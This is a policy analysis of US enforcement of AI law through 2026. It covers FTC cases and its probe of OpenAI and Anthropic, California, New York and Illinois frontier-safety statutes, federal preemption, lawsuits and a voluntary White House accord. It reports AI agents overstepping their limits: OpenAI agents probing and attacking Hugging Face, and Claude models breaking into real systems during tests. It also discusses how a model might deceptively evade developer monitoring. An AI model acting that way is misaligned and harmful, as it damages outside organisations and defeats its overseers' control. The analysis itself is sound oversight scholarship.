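The FTC continued to sue companies that lied about AI products. The table lists the main cases in DiResta's review, several of which had proposed settlements that were not yet final.

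| Company | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | It overstated how accurately its tool could detect AI-written text | Ban on false or unsupported claims |
| Air AI | It misled small businesses about earnings and refunds | $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities |
| FBA Machine | It falsely guaranteed income from online shops that used AI software | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended, and a similar ban |
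| MindSift, 1010 Digital Works and a media conglomerate | They falsely claimed to target advertising by listening to people's conversations | $930,000 in total |

None of these companies trains frontier models. DiResta describes a "dual approach" in which the agency pursues deception but has pulled back from cases about what AI products can do.

The change was smaller than it sounds, because the Biden-era FTC also focused its AI enforcement mostly on false claims. IAPP notes that those earlier cases had support from both parties. The main exception besides Rytr was an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to adopt detailed safeguards against bias and privacy harms in its biometric AI systems. In cases like Rite Aid's, the FTC comes closest to supervising how a company manages a risky system, and DiResta's list of recent actions includes no similar case.

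The FTC did look at frontier developers in one area soon after the Plan. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test for and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting lawbreaking. A study can't by itself produce a penalty, but staff can use what they learn to open a case. The inquiry shows that the call to avoid burdening innovation didn't exempt the biggest developers from scrutiny, though it also fit the administration's priority of protecting children online.

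The same is true of a policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026. Under it, a company may be deceiving customers if it designs an AI system to pursue undisclosed objectives at the expense of accurate answers. Unintended errors in a model's output would not count, and a company could protect itself with a clear and conspicuous disclosure. The proposal resembles the Action Plan's demand, which OpenAI had not requested, for models free from "top-down ideological bias". It could burden a company whose chatbot answers millions of political questions more than the Rytr theory did.

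### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first publicly confirmed federal investigation into whether frontier developers could control their own agents came in 2026. OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses and then attacked it on a large scale. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

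On 30 September, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Reuters called it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The companies had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

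The incidents don't fully explain why the FTC acted. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the agency had opened its investigation before the OpenAI incident. An agency official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent. The agency has an interest in this account because it would not want to appear to have needed a scandal to act. Still, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start to the summer, well before the investigation became public.

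The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their records show. An unfairness case would be harder, since the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the known victims were mostly organisations whose systems the agents entered.

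The Rytr decision would be a weak defence, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with the reviews, whereas in these incidents the companies' own agents did the damage, some of them during tests the companies had set up. Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable when the instructions they give agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. That is consistent with his 2024 dissent, which concerned responsibility for what other people do.

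Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations, and an official identified METR, a research group that tests frontier models, as one of them. METR may hold evidence that the developers would not volunteer. But an evaluator that expects the government to demand its files may write less down, and developers may show it less.

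On 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, the same day the company was pitching its share sale to investors. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but named only Anthropic (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

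One ordinary explanation for the attention is that Anthropic had disclosed earlier that month that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of them run by US government agencies. But the company was also in court against the Pentagon, and an administration that wanted to punish it would have found the investigation useful. Public reports since then describe no complaint or settlement, so people outside the investigating agency can't yet tell how strong its evidence is.

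### Staff, money and the president's control

The FTC has taken on this work with fewer people. In 2025 Ferguson told a House panel that 94 employees had left that year, leaving 1,221, and that the agency could do its job with 1,100, as Godoy reported for Reuters. He said the smaller staff would be enough partly because the agency had shifted away from writing rules. His budget proposal for 2026 would have cut more than $18 million and 32 posts from consumer protection, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff*.

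Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for 2026, down about 10 percent from $425.7 million in 2025. That paid for 1,100 full-time posts, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, about a sixth fewer than the agency had at the start of 2025. Ferguson has since requested $426.7 million and 1,183 posts for 2027, telling MLex (2026) that the agency faces expensive lawsuits and needs antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. About half of the posts would go to consumer protection, where staff also handle robocalls, scams and children's privacy.

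Two 50-page demands can produce an enormous number of documents for FTC staff to understand. The FTC doesn't say in the main part of its request how many of its staff could read an agent's logs and judge whether the safeguards were reasonable. If it has only a few, it will depend on the companies to explain their own records, which is the kind of information capture that most worries people about frontier AI. The cuts look more like general shrinkage than a favour to AI companies, since the 2026 proposal included larger cuts to antitrust enforcement, but developers still benefit from them.

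The larger change is in who controls the FTC. The agency typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). Trump fired both Democrats in March 2025. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, learned that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). At the time, the law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

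On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that protecting FTC commissioners from removal without cause was unconstitutional. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The president can now fire a commissioner for pursuing a company the president favours. In April 2026 the agency had just two commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, and told Congress that it needed its budget "to effectively pursue President Trump's agenda".

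Without minority-party commissioners, the agency's decisions are also harder to check. The public learned what was wrong with the original Rytr order from long dissents by two minority-party commissioners. When the agency reversed the order a year later, no commissioner who had voted for it was left to defend it.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that oversees the administration's AI policy ("Super Intelligence" is its name for AI in general). In October the group told companies to immediately report and fix incidents involving AI agents. Ferguson therefore decides whether to bring cases against OpenAI or Anthropic while also helping to run the president's dealings with them. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but has also said that the government can use existing law against AI companies that cause harm, so Ferguson could cite either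 view, depending on what the president wants at the time.

### Stopped, redirected or delayed?

The policy has stopped very little visible enforcement. The FTC cancelled one order, against a company that doesn't build frontier models, and its chairman had set out the legal grounds for doing so before the Plan existed. The FTC's lawsuits against larger companies went ahead.

There is better evidence that federal enforcement was redirected than that it was reduced. The FTC gave up a legal theory that could have made developers liable for their customers' misuse, brought no new case like the one against Rite Aid, and moved away from writing rules. It focused instead on false advertising, children's safety and accuracy in chatbots, where the administration had its own reasons to act. AI companies wanted only some of these changes.

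It is harder to establish that industry-friendly policy delayed enforcement. From January 2025 to the summer of 2026, the FTC took no public action over whether frontier developers could control their models. But the FTC's AI orders under Biden hadn't dealt with that problem either, and there was less for a consumer protection agency to investigate until AI agents began entering other people's systems. If FTC officials are right about the timing, the agency began investigating before public pressure peaked. That pressure probably explains why an investigation that started quietly in the summer had led to demands for documents and testimony by the end of October.

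An order against OpenAI or Anthropic could also last less than its nominal 20 years. Because Rytr consented and waived its procedural rights, the commission could cancel the order against it without first issuing a formal notice or waiting for a reply, and nobody had to argue for keeping the order. A developer that settles with the current FTC could ask a friendlier future commission to cancel its order in the same way.

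## Can states enforce their own frontier AI laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, while Congress has not. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, so a large developer can't sensibly avoid those states. State attorneys general can also seek fines for a first offence, which the FTC usually can't. How effective state enforcement is depends on what legislators cut from the laws, what state officials can find out, and whether the federal government lets the laws stand.

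### What California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original bill would have created a state division to supervise frontier developers and let the attorney general sue them before any harm occurred. Anthropic objected to both provisions in a July letter that asked for deterrence instead of "pre-harm enforcement". In August, Wiener removed the division and limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. He also replaced the requirement that developers provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a lower standard, "reasonable care". He said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, but not all.

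This amendment can be traced to its origin more clearly than most changes to AI bills, because it matches a written request and a sponsor acknowledged the connection. Whether it harmed the public is much less clear, because the amended bill still gave the state plenty to enforce. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that developers would have had to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, pay for annual outside audits and maintain a kill switch.

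Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, but so had eight of California's members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom said he objected because the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead.

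The following June, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies choose and disclose their own safeguards and others check their claims. Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a much narrower bill, to require these disclosures from the largest developers, and he credited the group in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The basic design of SB 53 therefore came from the governor's experts.

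The experts' report names three key instruments of transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The findings at the start of the September 2025 bill repeat that sentence but leave out third-party evaluations (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Legislators also cut the July version's requirement for outside audits from 2030. The experts' advice doesn't account for these cuts. The San Francisco Public Press attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying (Winshell, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025).

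Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as staff. The main protections in SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws for protection. Employees who qualify can sue, but according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025), they can win only court orders and attorneys' fees.

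Lobbying explains the missing audits better than expert advice does, since the experts favoured outside checks. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill, so Wiener also needed one the governor would sign, and Newsom may have had his own doubts about audits. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and warned Newsom in a public letter about the cost of compliance for small companies. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The final law's revenue threshold addresses that objection, but the objection doesn't show that companies above the threshold needed relief from audits.

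### New York cut its penalties and Illinois brought back audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, according to *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

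The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also replaced a threshold based on computing costs with California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The original proposal by Alex Bores, the bill's author, included outside audits, but legislators removed those before the bill passed (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

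| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE as passed (New York, 2025) | RAISE as amended (New York, 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
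| Outside audits | Every year | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | Up to $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |
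| Who may sue | Attorney general | Attorney general; whistleblowers over retaliation | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle the most serious risks | No specific protection | No specific protection | Employees, with added duties for companies to handle internal reports |

New York's amendments included concessions, but they also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, including new reporting requirements. Large developers will pay for the office through compulsory fees, which neither California's law nor earlier versions of RAISE included. Rulemaking power lets a regulator close a loophole without returning to the legislature, where companies have the most lobbyists. The fees also give the office some protection against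 the kind of budget cuts that have shrunk the FTC.

The companies' part in these amendments is harder to establish than Anthropic's part in SB 1047. Anthropic had complained about some of RAISE's definitions, and the final version uses several of California's. Any company operating in both states benefits when the laws match. But Hochul had her own reasons to want them to match. She signed the bill eight days after President Trump ordered his officials to act against a "patchwork" of state AI laws, and a law that resembled California's was easier to defend.

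Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies much of the California and New York laws but adds the audits that both had dropped. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties to publish a safety framework and submit to audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

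OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, while trade groups criticized it, according to the news aggregator Particle News. This is evidence that companies don't try to defeat audits wherever they can. But the audits in SB 315 are fairly undemanding. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor confirms that a company is meeting its own standards. The auditor has no state standard to compare those with, so a company that promises little should find the audit easy to pass.

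The fall in penalties matters more than the table shows. For a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. Even a developer certain to be caught would save money by skipping any safeguard that cost more than $1 million per violation. OpenAI has said its recent security improvements came at "great cost" and delayed its research, which suggests they cost far more than $1 million.

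SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can now fine a developer for a false statement or a missed report even if it hurt nobody. SB 1047's largest fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat. A fine would also bring bad publicity, which a company selling shares to the public might fear more than the fine itself.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. While the bill was pending, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage the risks, and must then comply with what they wrote.

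The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers send summaries of risk from models they use internally to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to the statute as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must report to the governor and legislature on the incidents it hears about, but must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity (Counsel Stack). The first report isn't due until 2027.

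*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53's approach but acknowledges that it is unfinished. The study argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws. In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, the study still treated some basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

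The study describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which seems to overstate what the law does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) found "no systematic way to verify compliance" in the law and predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, the late cut to whistleblower protection weakened one of the few ways the state could learn of a breach.

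Several people who worked on the study have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the federal AI Action Plan and an adviser on the study, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, joined the state emergency office that receives developers' reports. All three finished their work on the study before they moved, and the state needs people like Chen. But few people understand these laws well, and the companies can hire them.

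The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks, in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that this rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

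Whoever was right, the dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to their own promises. The attorney general can prove a breach of a precise framework more easily than a breach of a vague one, which lets the company argue that it complied. A developer's lawyers will therefore prefer vague wording, and SB 53 does little to stop them.

The larger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical words. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that definition to the attack. It has four categories, three of which require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but several things must be true at once:

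1. The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two conditions but had the most trouble with the third. They also noticed that the definition is circular. Officials often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until they have the details that a report is meant to provide.

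California's officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned of it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

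Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text partly supports him. Both SB 1047 and RAISE as first passed counted a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident. Each still required evidence that the incident had increased the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed, but neither made reporting depend on deception. The change in definition attracted less attention than the audits or the fines, but it mattered most when an incident happened.

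The attack also changed what OpenAI asked for. In August 2026 the company urged California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but may also be necessary. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had argued against regulation by citing its costs to small companies.

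Newsom's administration went well beyond that request in November. It recommended in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout development, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had already signed two bills that autumn, one creating a framework for independent verification organizations and the other a registry of AI auditors. Most of the new proposals need legislation, though, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so companies that failed to persuade his advisers can make the same case to the next governor.

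Enforcement has been slower than lawmaking. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack, and he has been building up an AI oversight programme in his office, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53. A year without a fine proves little, because an attorney general needs time to build a first case. But the state's reading of the law has already excluded one of the most serious incidents so far.

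### How Washington has tried to override state laws

Congress can grant the preemption that most of the large developers asked for in 2025, because the Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law. An agency can sometimes preempt state law through regulations if Congress has given it the authority, but a president can't do it alone.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, hoping to satisfy the rules for budget bills, but it lost support among both Republicans and Democrats. Some feared losing state protections for children and performers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Republican leaders then considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but it was not added.

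Trump turned to the powers he already had. His order of 11 December 2025 gave several agencies tasks:

- **The Justice Department** had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- **The Commerce Department** had to list state laws that it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them.
- **Other agencies** had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
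- **The Federal Communications Commission and the FTC** had to consider whether federal reporting standards or consumer protection law could displace state rules.
- **White House advisers**, including David Sacks, had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order did not cancel any state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Its most obvious argument is that California is regulating commerce across the whole country, since developers release the same model everywhere. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though it mainly affected farmers in other states. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike can survive even if it has large effects in other states.

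Companies can also challenge state laws on constitutional grounds. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and said that it violated the right to free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (The American Bazaar). The ruling is mildly encouraging for SB 53, which also requires disclosure, but it was preliminary, and a court could treat safety plans differently from training data.

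The funding conditions and the threat of lawsuits may deter or weaken state AI laws even if the federal government never wins in court. A state that depends on a federal grant has to weigh the money against an AI bill, and a legislator may soften the bill to avoid a Justice Department lawsuit. New York's amendments fit that pattern, since the legislature approved them after the order. But seven months after Trump threatened to sue, Illinois passed the strictest audit requirement of the three.

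Only Congress could settle the matter quickly. Its members have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also have written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

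By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's October draft falls between the two bills in strength, since the power it gives to block models would be hard to use.

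In 2025, supporters of federal preemption offered the states nothing in return. A year later they were offering disclosure rules, and then a federal power to stop a release. The state laws probably account for some of this change, because they give members of Congress something to trade and give companies a reason to want a deal. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### One national standard, or no enforcer?

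The best argument for a single federal rule is that a company trains a frontier model once and sells it across the country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. National security strengthens the argument. Arnold and Llerena, who want stricter reporting, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. They also point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal models, so an Illinois agency could receive a warning that federal officials never hear about. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still thinks federal regulation is better.

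Companies more often complain about having to obey many different laws. This complaint is reasonable for AI law in general, which includes state rules on hiring, insurance, deepfakes and chatbots, but it is weaker for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies, calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard. The remaining differences are fairly easy to manage. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet New York's and Illinois's deadlines, and California's too unless lives are in imminent danger.

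Harmonizing state laws also has a drawback, because three states that copy the same definition also copy its mistakes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that governments increasingly agree on the broad outline of frontier regulation but still disagree about definitions and scope. After the Hugging Face attack, this disagreement looks like a reason to let several states try different wording for a while. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related argument for starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

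The case against preemption is strongest when Congress removes state laws without replacing them. Without SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, no US statute would require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. The FTC could still pursue deception, but with fewer staff and a chairman the president can dismiss. In February, Bonta similarly warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its gridlock on AI and data protection.

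A weak federal law could also leave a gap. A national version of SB 53 would keep the frameworks and reports, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 is unfit to be a national standard because nobody checks compliance. The group quotes Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough". Copying it nationally while blocking state laws would freeze the rules where California started, just as the state's own officials were asking for more.

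Even temporary preemption could do lasting damage to enforcement. If Congress enacted a three-year ban in early 2027 and it covered the Illinois law, the audits due to begin in 2028 couldn't start until 2030. New York's new office would have nothing to enforce in the meantime and might lose the specialists it had hired. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in force until a federal agency has the staff, rules and legal power to replace them. A company that mainly wanted consistent rules would have little reason to object, so a company's response would be evidence of what it wanted.

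### Suing under older state laws

States don't need an AI statute to act against a developer. Every state has a consumer protection law similar to the FTC's, and its attorney general can enforce it without waiting for the federal government. After the Hugging Face attack, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states, including Alabama, in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Later in August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced that he had subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection law. OpenAI is obliged to answer a subpoena, so Alabama, which has no frontier AI statute, had a stronger claim to the company's records than California had under SB 53's reporting rules.

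Bird and Marshall are both Republicans, as is Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who has gone furthest. On 28 September he asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, an order that would apply while the case continues. It would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

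The request about minors is easier to grant because it concerns how OpenAI treats customers in Florida. To stop model development, a Florida judge would have to use a law written to address misleading sales to control research done mostly in California. The judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail, a question the three states with frontier laws have not fully answered. Uthmeier may well get less than he asked for, but a lawsuit lets him demand internal documents, which could matter more than the injunction.

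These cases might survive federal preemption. The June draft in Congress would have blocked state laws "targeting" the development of AI models, and a general ban on deceiving consumers doesn't target AI. OpenAI could reply that an order to stop building models does what Congress wanted to prevent. Congress could settle the point with one sentence, so companies have a strong interest in its wording.

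Private groups can sue too. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, the trade publication Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

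The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, California has allowed private plaintiffs to sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that a group could qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice it objected to. If the nonprofits pass that test, they still have to convince a judge that building a dangerous model is an unfair business practice even before the model has hurt anyone, and that a court should be the one to stop it. Both arguments would be hard to make under a law that people mostly use against false advertising and hidden fees.

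The suit has one advantage over every other kind of enforcement discussed here. The industry can lobby a legislature for narrower definitions, press Congress to override the states or support a friendlier candidate for attorney general, but none of these removes a plaintiff who already has a case in court. However, both this suit and Florida's use the companies' public warnings about AI against them. If judges treat such warnings as admissions of wrongdoing, developers will have good reason to publish fewer of them, and state officials already depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

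## Who checks the developers when oversight is voluntary?

Congress has not given any federal agency the power to test a frontier model before its release. Officials can demand documents after something has gone wrong, as the FTC did in October 2026, but both they and private evaluators can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In the autumn of 2026, the White House and the largest developers put this voluntary arrangement in writing.

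### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which also build AI models, did not sign. The accord's name follows an order Trump signed the same day, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

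Some reports call the same agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That is the title on the signed document, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but Trump published it under the other name, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #83*.

The text takes up one page, with a second for signatures. It describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

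1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

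The design resembles what US law requires for the accounts of listed companies, which must have internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But a listed company's auditor must register with a public oversight board that inspects its work, and the company must publish the auditor's opinion. The Accord has no equivalent rules. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out.

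The fourth layer may also be weaker than it looks. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors if he objected to their safety committee's work. Trump told reporters that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, though he named no members. But the text provides only for committees of the companies' own boards.

The agreement is also softly worded, stating that companies "should" implement the four layers. The Indian news agency ANI, in a report carried by webindia123, paraphrased this as "must" and wrote that the document "mandates" the controls, which made the agreement sound much stricter than it is. The firmest language comes near the end, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

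The Accord doesn't give the government access to any model, set a penalty or require companies to report incidents. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces no fine even if it is caught, so the Accord itself gives companies no financial reason to comply. Any pressure has to come from customers, employees, investors or other laws.

### Who wrote it?

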